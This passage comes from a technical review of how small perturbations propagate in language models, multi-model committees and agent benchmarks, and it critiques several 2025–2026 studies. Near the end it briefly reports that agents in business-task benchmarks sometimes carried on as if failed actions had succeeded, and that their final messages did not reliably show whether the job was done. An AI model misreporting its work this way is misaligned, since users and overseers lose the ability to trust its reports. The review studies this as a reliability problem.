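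Greedy decoding behaves the same way. A difference too small to change a token has no effect on the output, but one that is large enough changes it abruptly. "Stable chaos" therefore describes the experiment better than "chaos", though it is still an analogy. For most purposes, it is enough to say that the model is sensitive to small changes when the top tokens are nearly tied.

Smoothing such a system can change its behavior. *Stable chaos* (2009) describes a system in which a steep slope replaced the jump. Even very slight smoothing produced some chaotic motion, but the average exponent stayed negative until the slope became gentle enough.

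### Feeding back an average in place of a token

A language model can also run without the jump. Jones (2026), in *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback*, a paper from October, gave the model an average of all the token embeddings at each step, weighted by their probabilities, in place of one chosen token:

F(x) = Σᵢ pᵢ(x) eᵢ

Here x is the vector from the previous step, eᵢ is the embedding of token i, and pᵢ(x) is the probability the model assigns to that token given x. When a small edit swaps the probabilities of "+" and "−", as in the first section's example (52.5% and 47.5%), the average moves only 5% of the way from one embedding to the other. Small differences can therefore pass from one step to the next.

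Jones kept everything else fixed. The model always saw the same short chat prompt followed by a single vector, so the context didn't grow. To measure the exponent, Jones started a second copy of the loop at a distance of 10⁻⁶ from the first. After each step, Jones recorded how far apart the copies were and moved the second back to 10⁻⁶ from the first. The exponent is the average logarithm of the growth in distance per step, measured over 300 steps after a 300-step warm-up. If the distance typically grows to 1.35 × 10⁻⁶, the exponent is ln 1.35, or 0.30 per step. This method doesn't work on ordinary text, because no two tokens are that close together.

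The models ranged from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. In 11 of 14 models, changing the temperature was enough to produce chaos. At the temperatures with the strongest chaos, the models with 7 to 8 billion parameters had exponents between 0.30 and 0.88 per step, so a difference of 10⁻⁶ would grow to about 1 within 15 to 50 steps.

The derivative of the loop explains why the temperature matters:

DF = (1/T) × C × J

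J describes how much the network stretches a difference on the way to its final hidden state. C, the covariance of the embeddings, describes how widely the model spreads its probability over tokens with different embeddings. At a low temperature, one token usually has almost all the probability, so C is close to zero and a small difference disappears. At a high enough temperature, 1/T is so small that every difference shrinks. In four long tests, Jones found chaos only at temperatures between about 0.6 and 1.9, and some temperatures in that range produced repeating loops instead.

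Jones also steered the models by adding a fixed vector to their hidden states. In one range of temperatures and steering strengths, 30% of the settings for Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct were chaotic over 300 steps. But when Jones continued 192 of these runs for 100,000 steps, 49 settled into a repeating loop. A short run can therefore look chaotic when it isn't, even where the exponent is easy to compute.

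Another result is strong evidence that the chaos is not a numerical accident. As the steering strength changed, a loop that repeated every 3 steps began to repeat every 6 steps, then every 12, 24 and so on, until it became chaotic. Each interval of steering strength between these doublings was shorter than the last, by a factor that reached 4.6688. In a large class of simple chaotic systems, this factor approaches Feigenbaum's constant, about 4.6692. Computer-checked proofs establish that three of the repeating loops exist, but Jones has not proved that the chaos continues forever.

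The most probable tokens don't always show what the loop is doing. In one run, the seven most probable tokens and their order stayed the same for all 2,000 steps, but the underlying probabilities never repeated and the exponent was 0.091. In the DeepSeek experiment, by contrast, the difference between the hidden states stayed small or shrank before the texts diverged.

### How far this is from ordinary text

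| | Greedy text generation | Continuous feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Passed to the next step | the embedding of one token | an average of all embeddings |
| What the model sees | the prompt and all the text so far | a fixed prompt and one vector |
| How a small difference changes | stays small or shrinks, then jumps | grows exponentially at chaotic settings |
| Lyapunov exponent | no reliable estimate | measured at up to 0.88 per step in models of 7 to 8 billion parameters |

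As the temperature approaches zero, the average becomes the embedding of a single token, except at an exact tie. Each step of the loop then depends only on the previous token, so in Qwen2.5-0.5B the loop would have to start repeating within 151,936 steps, the size of the model's vocabulary. The continuous loop therefore can't be chaotic in this limit, which corresponds to greedy decoding. In ordinary greedy decoding, each new token depends on the whole text, so generation can continue for much longer without repeating. Jones describes ordinary sampled generation as a different system and doesn't claim that it is chaotic in this sense.

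The continuous version was chaotic more often with a longer memory. When Qwen2.5-7B received its last 8 or 16 averaged vectors, it was chaotic at more than four in five of the temperatures tested, compared with one in three when it received only the last vector. Some experimental reasoning methods, such as Soft Thinking, feed averaged vectors back to the model in a growing context, so these results may apply more directly to them.

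Jones tested Soft Thinking by changing only how many prompts the computer processed together, which alters rounding in the calculations. Qwen2.5-7B gave different answers to 21% of 256 GSM8K problems, compared with 2.3% under greedy decoding. However, it solved fewer than a third of the problems with Soft Thinking and 89% with greedy decoding, so unfinished or confused reasoning could explain much of the difference. In three reasoning models that handled the method better, almost all the changed answers came from problems where the model had reached a length limit. When a model finished within the limits in both runs, only 3 of 480 answers changed.

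A Lyapunov exponent can also depend more on the experiment than on the model. Vera Zúñiga (2026), in *What Iterated Self-Feeding Probes of Language Models Measure*, arranged tokens in a ring and had a model repeatedly replace each one based on its neighbours. Two rings started out differing in one token and used the same random numbers, and the exponent measured how fast the number of differing tokens grew. The exponent varied by only 0.051 across ten models, but it ranged from 0.122 to 0.804 when the temperature and the number of visible neighbours changed.

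The ring also produced a sharp transition at a particular temperature, which Vera Zúñiga measured to three decimal places before tracing it to the experiment's design. At low temperatures, one model filled most of the ring with line breaks. Adding a single start-of-text token reduced the share of the most common token from 74% to 24%. The exponent did reflect something about the model, since it rose during training from slightly below zero to about 0.18 while the ring stayed the same. But the model can overwrite a changed token in the ring, which it can't do in ordinary generation. When Vera Zúñiga inserted a wrong token into ordinary text from three small models, the difference remained in every trial.

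In a direct test, Jones found no sign that chaos in the continuous loop makes ordinary answers worse. Jones gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 4,000 multiplications of two-digit numbers and checked whether the continuous loop for each prompt was chaotic. The model's ordinary sampled answers were 7.1 percentage points less accurate on the prompts with chaotic loops. But those prompts also had harder multiplications. After Jones adjusted for difficulty, the answers were 0.15 points more accurate on the prompts with chaotic loops, a difference well within the range of chance.

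## Switching off weak signals inside a Qwen model

*Cognitive Activation and Chaotic Dynamics in Large Language Models* (Li, Leng and colleagues, March 2025) argued that reasoning in language models is chaotic, the year before Jaca and colleagues made a similar argument. It reported that switching off the weakest 5% of the signals inside a Qwen model cut its accuracy on exam questions by more than 20%. Yet engineers can switch off 40% of the signals in similar models to make them faster, usually losing only one or two percentage points of accuracy.

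### Cognitive activation

A trained model can handle very different problems even though its parameters don't change with the prompt. Li and colleagues explain this by "cognitive activation", in which the output of one step determines what information the next step draws from the parameters. They describe it at three levels. Within a single pass, each layer's output affects how the next layer uses its parameters. As the model writes, each new token becomes part of the input for the next one. In a chain of thought, each stretch of reasoning shapes the next.

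The theory starts by treating inputs as rules for using parameters. In the formula y = wx, where w is the fixed parameter and x is the input, an input of 3 gives 3w, which can be read as a rule for using w. Li and colleagues present as a theorem that the input to any part of a language model determines such a rule. The same is true of any formula with an input and a parameter, including many that nobody would say can reason. The theory restates the feedback described in the first section, and whether that feedback is chaotic has to be measured.

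Li and colleagues also split the model's final hidden states for the prompt "Cats are animals" into contributions from the feed-forward blocks (55.8%), attention (44.2%) and the original embeddings (0.0009%). They suggest that the original input is therefore little more than a minor perturbation, but the embeddings can still determine the whole result because the model computes all the other contributions from them.

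### The quasi-Lyapunov exponent

The standard Lyapunov exponent assumes that a system applies the same rule indefinitely. A language model has a fixed number of layers, each with its own parameters, so Li and colleagues define a quasi-Lyapunov exponent that counts layers instead of time:

λ(m,n) = lim(|δₘ|→0) (1 / (n − m)) ln(|δₙ| / |δₘ|)

Here δₘ is a small change to the hidden states at layer m, and δₙ is the resulting difference at layer n. If a change of 0.01 at layer 10 becomes a difference of 0.04 at layer 30, the exponent is ln(4) / 20, or about 0.069 per layer. Li and colleagues interpret a positive value as the kind of sensitivity found in chaotic systems.

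However, hidden states also get longer through the layers. In the model that Li and colleagues tested, hidden-state length grew by just under 8% per layer from layer 10 to layer 38, or about 4.5 times over 20 layers. A difference that grows only fourfold over 20 layers therefore shrinks relative to the hidden state, even though its exponent is positive. Relative size matters because the model normalizes the hidden state before each block. A second version of the exponent makes the initial change a percentage of the hidden state, but it doesn't adjust the final difference for the growth in length.

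A separate definition covers generated tokens:

λₘ(X₀) = lim(|δ₀|→0) (1/m) ln(|δₘ| / |δ₀|)

Here X₀ is the prompt's embeddings, δ₀ is a small change to them, and δₘ is the difference between the embeddings of the two texts after m more tokens. Li and colleagues report no measurements of this exponent. As noted earlier, a small enough change to the prompt alters no tokens under greedy decoding unless two tokens are exactly tied. The two texts then differ only by the original change, so the exponent is ln(1) / m, which is zero.

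### Changing one number

For their first experiment, Li and colleagues gave the model the prompt "Cats are animals". The model represents each token by 5,120 numbers. They changed one number for one token by 0.01 and, in a separate trial, another number by 1% of its value. They did this at layers 10, 20, 30 and 39, and each time examined the next layer's output. They labelled a number in that output divergent if it moved by more than the original change, and convergent otherwise.

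The labels in the shallower layers were mostly convergent, while the deeper layers had many more divergent ones. Li and colleagues conclude that the deeper layers contain chaotic regions, which they associate with both creativity and errors.

Labelling each number separately can hide growth in the overall difference. Suppose the change of 0.01 moves all 5,120 numbers for that token by 0.001 each. Each number then has an exponent of ln(0.1), or −2.3, and counts as convergent. But the norm of the whole difference is 0.001 × √5,120, or about 0.072, which is about seven times the original change.

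Rounding might account for some of the divergent labels. In BF16, neighbouring numbers between 2 and 4 are about 0.016 apart. If the model ran in this format, a number in that range could only stay the same or move by at least that much, and after a change of 0.01, any such move would be labelled divergent. Since hidden states grow in magnitude with depth, deeper layers should contain more numbers of this size, and so more divergent labels. Running the test in FP32 with several sizes of change would show how much of the pattern remains. The test would also need more than one prompt and more than a couple of coordinates.

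### Setting the smallest activations to zero

The larger experiment used 11,528 Chinese multiple-choice questions from CMMLU, a benchmark covering 67 subjects. Li and colleagues call the questions a random sample, but *Rethinking LLM Language Adaptation* (2024) puts the whole benchmark at about 11,500 questions, so the experiment seems to have used nearly all of it.

Activations are the numbers a model computes as it processes an input. Li and colleagues ranked each layer's output activations by absolute value and set the smallest to zero. Two people then judged whether the model's replies were correct or irrelevant to the question.

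Zeroing 5% of the activations lowered accuracy by more than 20%. With a finer step, accuracy still fell by nearly 14%. The paper's text gives this step as 0.5%, but the figure caption gives it as 0.5 per thousand, or 0.05%. For a token with 5,120 activations, 5% is 256 of them, 0.5% is about 26, and 0.05% is two or three. It is also unclear whether the falls are in percentage points or relative to the original accuracy.

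The model's name is also a problem. Li and colleagues call it Qwen2-14B and say it has 40 layers, uses 5,120 numbers per token and was trained on 3 trillion tokens. They cite the *Qwen2 Technical Report* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2024), but none of the five models listed there fits. The closest name is Qwen2-57B-A14B, a mixture-of-experts model that uses 14 billion parameters for each token, but it has 28 layers and 3,584 numbers per token. Yang and colleagues trained most of the Qwen2 models on 7 trillion tokens and give 3 trillion as the figure for the previous series, Qwen1.5. The 14-billion-parameter model in the later Qwen2.5 series doesn't fit either, because it has 48 layers (*Qwen2.5-1M Technical Report*, 2025).

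The model was probably Qwen1.5-14B. *Linguistic Minimal Pairs Elicit Linguistic Similarity in Large Language Models* (2024) lists it with 5,120 numbers per token and 41 layers, apparently counting the embeddings as a layer. Qwen's download page for Qwen1.5-14B is tagged "qwen2", which could explain the mistake. The original Qwen-14B has the same dimensions, so the description alone doesn't rule it out.

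### Why a fall in accuracy is not evidence of chaos

In a chaotic system, one small difference at the start grows on its own. Li and colleagues zeroed weak signals at every layer, which introduced a new difference about 40 times in each pass. Such differences can build up even in a system that shrinks them. Suppose each layer halves any difference, and zeroing then adds 1 unit. The difference is 1 after the first layer, 1.5 after the second and 1.75 after the third, and it levels off at 2. It never disappears, even though the layers themselves have an exponent of ln(0.5), or −0.69, and chaos requires a positive exponent.

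Zeroing is also a finite change rather than an infinitesimal one, because it removes each selected activation completely and can't remove fewer than one.

Accuracy is a poor measure of divergence. Damaging a part that the model relies on will make it less accurate, whether or not small differences grow exponentially. If the model were merely sensitive to small changes, some of its answers could also change from wrong to right. When Jiang and colleagues blanked out a word in Qwen-3.5-4B, they corrected more answers than they spoiled. Varying the size of a single initial change, as described in the previous section, would be a better test for exponential growth.

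### Models that work with 40% of their activations at zero

Engineers save time by setting small activations to zero, a technique they call activation sparsity. When an activation is zero, the parameters that would multiply it have no effect, so the processor doesn't need to load them from memory.

*Training-Free Activation Sparsity in Large Language Models* (Liu, Ponnusamy and colleagues, 2024) presents TEAL, a method for switching off weak activations without retraining the model. Each layer contains seven weight matrices, which are tables of parameters that multiply the activations. Before each multiplication, TEAL sets every activation below a threshold to zero. Liu and colleagues choose the thresholds in advance, using ordinary text, so that a given share of the activations falls below them. With half of the activations set to zero, models generated text up to 1.8 times as fast.

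The table shows the scores of two Llama models from 2024, in percent, as TEAL zeroed more of their activations.

| Model and test | None | 25% | 40% | 50% | 65% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, average of six tests | 68.1 | 67.7 | 66.2 | 63.4 | 53.0 |
| Llama-3-8B, MMLU | 65.1 | 64.6 | 62.7 | 59.7 | 44.5 |
| Llama-3-8B, GSM8K | 49.8 | 48.9 | 43.8 | 38.1 | 17.5 |
| Llama-3-70B, average of six tests | 80.4 | 80.2 | 79.3 | 78.3 | 73.1 |
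| Llama-3-70B, GSM8K | 81.1 | 80.4 | 78.8 | 78.2 | 64.4 |

MMLU, which is also multiple-choice, is the closest of these tests to CMMLU. Llama-3-8B lost only half a point on it with a quarter of its activations set to zero, five times the share that Li and colleagues zeroed. Accuracy on GSM8K fell more, probably because an error in one step of a solution affects the steps after it. Still, with 40% of activations set to zero, Llama-3-8B lost only 6 points on GSM8K and the larger model lost 2.3.

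Later methods refine the choice of activations to remove. *WINA* (2025) also accounts for the size of the parameters each activation multiplies, because a small activation can matter if those parameters are large. *RoShift* (Song, Seo and colleagues, 2026) transforms the activations first so that removing the smallest ones does less damage.

Song and colleagues tested two newer Qwen models. Zeroing 40% of activations with TEAL lowered the average score over 11 benchmarks by 1.3 points for Qwen2.5-7B and 1.9 for Qwen3-8B. Zeroing 50% with RoShift lowered it by 1.7 and 1.5 points, respectively. Qwen models in general are therefore not unusually fragile, though nobody in these studies tested the one that Li and colleagues probably used. The losses grow quickly beyond this range. At 60%, TEAL lowered scores by an average of 6.7 points across the five models in the comparison, and RoShift by 3.4.

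### Explaining the difference

Li and colleagues made a much smaller change than TEAL does. For activations that follow a bell curve centred on zero, Liu and colleagues derive the error that zeroing causes in the result of a multiplication, relative to the size of that result:

relative error = √(p − 2tφ(t))

Here p is the share of activations set to zero, t is the threshold in standard deviations, and φ(t) is the height of the standard bell curve at t. The derivation also assumes that activations and parameters are independent, which isn't true of a real model, so the results are approximate.

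| Share set to zero | Threshold (standard deviations) | Relative error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.006 | 0.03% |
| 5% | 0.063 | 0.8% |
| 40% | 0.52 | 19% |
| 50% | 0.67 | 27% |

Removing the smallest 5% of activations changes each multiplication very little because they are so close to zero. TEAL at 40% sparsity causes an error more than 20 times as large, yet most models lose only a point or two.

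The result for the finer step is even harder to believe. Zeroing the smallest 0.5% of a list of numbers changes the list by about 0.03%, while rounding the list to BF16 changes it by roughly 0.15%. If a change of 0.03% at each layer could lower a model's accuracy by nearly 14%, running models in BF16 should make them far less accurate. But Yuan and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B was on average as accurate in BF16 as in FP32.

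A difference between the two methods might explain part of the gap. TEAL zeroes only the numbers that enter a multiplication, while the residual connection carries the complete hidden state to later layers. Li and colleagues zeroed the layer's output itself, so later layers couldn't recover the removed values.

They also seem to have zeroed activations for every token, including the first ones in the prompt. Language models tend to attend heavily to the first few tokens, whatever those tokens are, so an error there can affect the whole text. When Liu and colleagues zeroed activations for all tokens except the initial ones, the model predicted text almost as well as when they left the first half of the text alone. Including the initial tokens hurt its predictions much more. They therefore applied TEAL only to the second half of the text in their MMLU test, and only to the tokens the model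 wrote in GSM8K.

The ranking may have made this worse. Li and colleagues describe ranking all the activations in a layer's output together, but hidden states differ greatly in magnitude from token to token. Tokens with small hidden states could therefore lose far more than 5% of their activations, while those with large ones lose almost none.

TEAL normally allows some matrices in a layer to have more zeros than others. Using the same share of zeros in every matrix lowered Llama-3-8B's average score by only another 0.1 points at 25% and 0.9 points at 40%, so TEAL's careful choice of thresholds is not the explanation.

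Damage to the initial tokens is the most plausible of these explanations, but the damage would have to be severe for such a small change to have such a large effect. An error in the code or scoring is also possible. Rerunning the experiment on Qwen1.5-14B could test both explanations, by leaving out the first few tokens in one condition and adding random noise of the same size in another. Until someone does this, the zeroing result is weak evidence even that the model is unusually fragile.

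### Which layers make a difference grow

Li and colleagues found convergence in shallow layers and divergence in deep ones, but Jaca and colleagues seem to have found the reverse. A third study, *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (Fernando and Guitchounts, 2026), used 1,000 passages of text to calculate how each layer of three models would stretch or shrink small changes in every direction. Its row in the table below describes Llama 3.1 8B.

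| Study | Change to the hidden states | First few layers | Middle layers | Last layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | one number, changed anew at each tested layer | not tested | mostly shrinks at layer 10, grows more with depth | grows |
| Jaca and colleagues | a small change near the start, followed through the model | grows quickly | holds steady | shrinks |
| Fernando and Guitchounts | all directions, one layer at a time | many directions stretch | few directions stretch | more directions stretch again |

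The findings on the early layers don't conflict. The shallowest layer that Li and colleagues tested was layer 10 of 40, so they couldn't have seen rapid growth in the first few layers. The convergence they found at layer 10 fits Fernando and Guitchounts's finding that layers 5 to 19 of the 32 in Llama 3.1 8B stretched only 17% to 30% of directions.

The findings for the last layers are harder to reconcile, but the experiments measured different kinds of change. Li and colleagues introduced a new change just before the layer they were measuring. Jaca and colleagues measured a change that had already passed through all the earlier layers, which turn it towards certain directions. Fernando and Guitchounts estimate that, by the end of Llama 3.1 8B, a change made at the first layer is confined to the equivalent of about seven directions out of 4,096. A late layer can shrink changes in those few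 directions and still stretch a new change that points elsewhere.

Jaca and colleagues also have some evidence that deep layers are more active. In the model they studied, the feed-forward blocks amplified differences most near the end, even though the overall difference was shrinking there. The overall difference is the more relevant measure for a change in the prompt, because it includes the effects of normalization, attention and the residual connections.

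Training causes most of the narrowing to a few directions. Fernando and Guitchounts studied OLMo 3 7B, whose developers released versions from different stages of its training. They found that the equivalent of about 326 directions survived from the first layer to the last before training, compared with about 42 afterwards.

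## Small differences in committees of models and multi-step agents

In a committee of models, each member reads what the others wrote. An agent reads the results of its own earlier actions, such as the files it opened or the booking it changed. In both cases, a single changed word at one step can affect later steps and lead to a different decision. But a later step can also reveal a mistake and give the system a chance to correct it.

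### Five models discussing a policy

*Chaotic Dynamics in Multi-LLM Deliberation* (Shimao, Khern-am-nuai and Kim, 2026) studied committees of five language models that discussed 12 policy scenarios, such as which of three health insurance systems a country should adopt. In each of 20 rounds, every member wrote an argument of up to 110 words and weighted the options by preference, with the weights adding up to 1. The members could see the last 15 arguments and a table of everyone's current preferences. At the end they voted privately, and the majority won.

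The researchers ran most committees 20 times with identical prompts at temperature zero. After each round they averaged the five members' preferences and measured how far apart the averages were in each pair of runs. If one run averages 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 for the three options and another averages 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the distance is √(0.1² + 0² + 0.1²), or 0.14. They then fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the mean distance, D(t), from round 3 to round 20:

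ln D(t) ≈ a + λt

The slope, λ, is their estimate of the Lyapunov exponent. The table shows λ for the health insurance scenario and the growth in distance it implies over those 17 rounds.

| Committee | Exponent per round | Growth in distance |
|---|---|---|
| One model, no roles | 0.0221 | 1.5 times |
| One model, assigned roles | 0.0541 | 2.5 times |
| Different models, no roles | 0.0947 | 5.0 times |
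| Different models, assigned roles | 0.0519 | 2.4 times |

The roles were a chair, who sought consensus, and four members who argued for welfare, rights, equity and security. The single-model committees used GPT-4.1-mini, and the mixed committees combined it with GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-3-mini. Roles and mixed models each raised the exponent, but the committee with both had an exponent less than half the 0.127 expected if their effects had simply added up.

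Assigning roles didn't always make a committee less stable. Across the 12 scenarios, roles raised GPT-4.1-mini's exponent in six and lowered it in the other six. The average rose from 0.025 to 0.037, but more than half of the increase came from a single scenario about immigration. In that scenario, all 20 runs reached the same decision without roles, but nine of the 20 departed from the most common decision with them. Roles also raised the exponent in this scenario for committees made up entirely of GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash or Grok-3.

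The effect of mixing models is harder to interpret, because mixing also introduced models that may be less stable on their own. In the immigration scenario without roles, a committee of five Gemini 2.5 Flash models had an exponent of 0.069, compared with 0.0045 for GPT-4.1-mini. A fairer test would compare the mixed committee with the average of five single-model committees, one for each of its members.

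In the immigration scenario, Shimao and colleagues got the largest improvement by deleting the chair's special instructions but keeping that member in the discussion. The exponent fell from 0.084 to 0.030, and all 20 runs reached the same decision, but a majority typically formed in round 16 instead of round 2. The chair had changed its preferred option 2.8 times per run on average, and every other member less than once. The chair had been told to weigh the others' views without favouring an outcome, so slight changes in their arguments may have been enough to sway it. Deleting these instructions lowered the exponent in all five scenarios tested, but only two of the reductions were statistically clear.

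Showing members only the last three arguments instead of 15 lowered the exponent in all four scenarios tested. Nobody checked whether either remedy made the decisions better or worse.

### Where the initial difference comes from

These runs started from identical prompts, so the initial difference that a Lyapunov exponent assumes must have had another source. When Shimao and colleagues sent one prompt to GPT-4.1-mini 20 times at temperature zero, the text and preferences varied in roughly 40% to 50% of trials. They attribute this to rounding on the provider's servers.

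The servers can introduce a new difference with every reply, and a full discussion contains 100 replies, so D(t) combines the growth of old differences with the arrival of new ones. If old differences never grew and each round only added a new random one of the same typical size, D(t) would increase with the square root of the number of rounds. The same straight-line fit to rounds 3 to 20 would then give an exponent of 0.051, close to the values for both committees with roles in the health insurance scenario. If two runs moved apart by the same amount in every round, the exponent would be 0.10, higher than any in the table.

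A positive exponent is therefore weak evidence of chaos here. Shimao and colleagues tested whether it could be due to chance by shuffling the order of the rounds. The test shows that the distance tends to rise over time, but a steady rise would pass it as easily as an exponential one. They describe the exponent as an empirical index of instability, and it serves that purpose reasonably well. The changed decisions are more informative because they matter to anyone using the committee, whatever the shape of the curve.

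The same randomness undermines their test of wording. They wrote the immigration scenario in six ways and ran each version once. Four runs ended in one decision and two in another, which they take as a sign that wording affects the decision. But nine of the 20 runs with identical wording also differed from the most common decision, so chance alone could easily produce a four-to-two split.

### One changed token in a committee

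*Low-Margin Branch Points in Deterministic LLM Deliberation* (Shimao and Khern-am-nuai, 2026) describes a later experiment that controlled the initial difference. It used five copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, in a setup where the whole discussion repeated exactly, and then altered the model's hidden state at one early token. When the top two candidate tokens were close, the text changed within the next ten tokens in 604 of 5,120 trials, or 12%. The text never changed in the 2,560 trials where the top token had a large lead, even when the alteration was as large as the hidden state.

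Shimao and Khern-am-nuai followed 15 of the altered discussions to the end. The text stayed different in all of them, but in 11 the members' preferences and the final decision didn't change. Three discussions ended with a different decision. The researchers selected these cases, so three in 15 is not an estimate of how often one token changes a decision. They also didn't compare the committees with a single model writing the same amount of text, so it is unclear whether such changes are more likely to affect the outcome in a committee.

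Discussion can also make runs converge. *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* (2026) models each member as having an anchor, a belief that it keeps returning to, and reports that discussions settled somewhere between the members' anchors. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* reports that when copies of one model debated each other, they moved towards end states that depended more on the model than on the topic.

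A committee of models could give the same answer on every run and still be biased. The theory in *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* predicts that a debate tips into a shared bias once the members' tendency to conform passes a threshold. Discussion also does not always improve the answer. In Kaushal and Singh's *DeliberationBench* (2026), choosing the best of several models' separate answers won 82.5% of comparisons, while the best method of discussion won 13.8%.

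### Succeeding on every run

Most agent benchmarks report the average success rate, which doesn't tell a user whether an agent that completed a task today will complete it again tomorrow. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) credits Yao and colleagues with introducing a measure for this in 2024, in a set of customer service tasks called τ-bench. The measure, pass^k, is the chance that all k runs of a task succeed. If pᵢ is the chance of success on task i and the runs are independent, then

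pass^k = mean of pᵢᵏ

Suppose two agents both succeed 80% of the time. The first has an 80% chance on every task, so its pass^8, the chance that all eight runs of a task succeed, is 0.8⁸, or 17%. The second always solves the same 80% of tasks and never solves the rest, so its pass^8 is 80%. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds. With eight runs, it is almost 100% for the first agent and still 80% for the second.

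Experimenters have to estimate these chances from a limited number of runs. If an agent succeeds in c of n runs, the estimate of pass^k for that task is the number of ways to choose k successful runs divided by the number of ways to choose any k runs. For eight successes in ten runs, the estimate of pass^5 is 56/252, or 22%. Calculating 0.8⁵ instead gives 33%. This shortcut is too high on average, because overestimating p raises the fifth power by more than underestimating p by the same amount lowers it.

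In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) ran models 20 times on each of 507 simulated business tasks, such as refunding an order or updating an insurance claim. A run counted as a success only if it left the company's records exactly as they should be. The last column of the table can be calculated from the other two.

| Model | Average success | Tasks solved in all 20 runs | Average success on the remaining tasks |
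|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% | 36% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% | 48% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 10.9% | 46% |

Claude Opus 5 solved nearly half of the tasks in all 20 runs. If it had the same 66.5% chance on every task, it would have solved only about 0.03% of them every time, so it resembles the second agent in the example more than the first. Kimi-K3 was 9 points behind on average success but 30 points behind on pass^20. Qwen3.8-27B solved 89.4% of the tasks at least once, but 78% of the tasks were ones it solved in some runs and failed in others. Some of this variation may come from the simulated customers, because their replies can also differ between runs.

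Other recent tests show similar gaps. On 17 scientific programming tasks in *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026), Claude Opus 5 had a pass@3 of 96.5% and a pass^3 of 77.1%. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), an agent passed 24 tasks at least once but only 12 of them every time. The share of tasks with varying results was also uncertain. For the same Claude Sonnet model with the same settings, it was 25% in one round of testing and 46% in a second, which used only some of the tasks.

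### From an early difference to a different outcome

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) reports on 60,000 runs by coding agents on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. The runs used three open models, each with two sets of tools and two temperature settings. Repeated runs typically diverged within the first 1% of the text. For one model, DeepSWE-preview, the median divergence point was the fifth token at temperature 1 and the 56th at temperature 0.

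In one example, two runs of Qwen3-32B at temperature zero produced the same first 93 tokens. The first run then continued with "search for the Paginator class". It searched a single file, chosen by guesswork, then put its new code in the wrong place and broke the program. The second run continued with "check the Django source code", searched the whole folder and fixed the problem.

This pair shows how a difference in phrasing could lead to a different outcome, but it doesn't show that the phrasing caused the difference, because later steps could also vary. Testing that would require continuing many times from each phrasing and comparing the success rates.

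Differences between runs on individual tasks largely cancel out in the overall score. Devstral-2, the strongest of the three models, scored between 61.8% and 65.0% in ten runs with one set of tools. Its pass^5, the chance that five attempts at a task all succeed, was only 49.1%. Bjarnason and colleagues expect longer tasks to be more variable because an early difference can affect more steps.

That depends on how often the agent corrects itself. Suppose a task has n steps, each with a chance e of an error that would ruin the result, and the agent notices and repairs a share r of its errors. If the steps are independent, the chance of success is

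(1 − e(1 − r))ⁿ

An agent that takes 20 steps, with a 2% chance of error at each, succeeds 67% of the time if it never repairs its errors. Repairing half of them raises this to 82%, and repairing nine in ten raises it to 96%. An agent can therefore be more reliable on a longer task than on a shorter one if it repairs more of its errors on the longer task.

The evidence is mixed on whether longer tasks make agents less consistent. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that operate business software, found the most variation between runs on tasks that involved several applications and the least on simpler ones. It attributes this to the greater number of decisions. Rabanser and colleagues found no clear relation between a task's difficulty and how well agents coped with changed conditions on GAIA, a set of 165 research tasks at three levels of difficulty. Some models gave more consistent results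 on the harder tasks, probably because they consistently failed them.

### Reworded instructions, changed tools and recovery

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models on GAIA and on 26 airline tasks from τ-bench. They reworded the instructions, changed the format of tool outputs (for example, "14:00:00" became "2:00 PM"), or made tools fail with 20% probability. Their robustness score is the accuracy after the change divided by the accuracy before it, capped at 1. The table compares two models on the airline tasks, using Princeton's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *Claude 3.5 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)*.

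| Change | GPT-5.2 | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| Reworded instructions | 0.872 | 0.737 |
| Different tool formats | 0.894 | 1.000 |
| Tool failures | 1.000 | 0.806 |

GPT-5.2's accuracy was 60.3%, so rewording would have lowered it to about 53%. With only 26 tasks, that drop could be due to chance, especially since scores are capped at 1, so chance can lower them but not raise them above "no effect". The pattern across all 15 models is stronger evidence. Most performed well despite failures and changed formats, but their sensitivity to rewording varied widely.

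Rabanser and colleagues find this counterintuitive, but it has a plausible explanation. A failed tool usually returns an error message, so the agent can try again, whereas an agent that misreads an instruction gets no such message. The consequences depend on the task. On τ-bench, most leading models lost little accuracy when the instructions changed, and Rabanser and colleagues suggest that the effect is limited because the tasks allow few valid sequences of actions. Several models lost much more on GAIA, where a slightly different reading can lead to a different web search and affect every later step.

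Recovering from errors is still a problem for agents in longer business tasks. Li, Ko and colleagues classified 80% of failed runs, on average, as cases where the agent didn't recover from a tool error, an unsuccessful search or an unmet condition, sometimes carrying on as if the action had worked. For Claude Opus 5 the share was 96%. This doesn't necessarily contradict the high scores for tool failures, because trying again can fix a temporary fault but not a request that breaks the company's rules. The categories also describe visible signs of trouble, which may not have caused the failure.

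Trying the whole task again helps only if the agent sometimes succeeds. In *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a test of multi-stage analysis, 11 of 13 agents had a pass^3 of zero on one type of decision, and the failures recurred across attempts. When an attempt does succeed, someone still has to recognise it. Li, Ko and colleagues found that many failed runs ended normally after making valid changes to the records, so neither the agent's final message nor the absence of an error reliably showed that it had done the job. Their benchmark identified successful runs by comparing the final records with the correct ones, which a company usually doesn't have in advance.

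## Whether more reliable reasoning means less creativity

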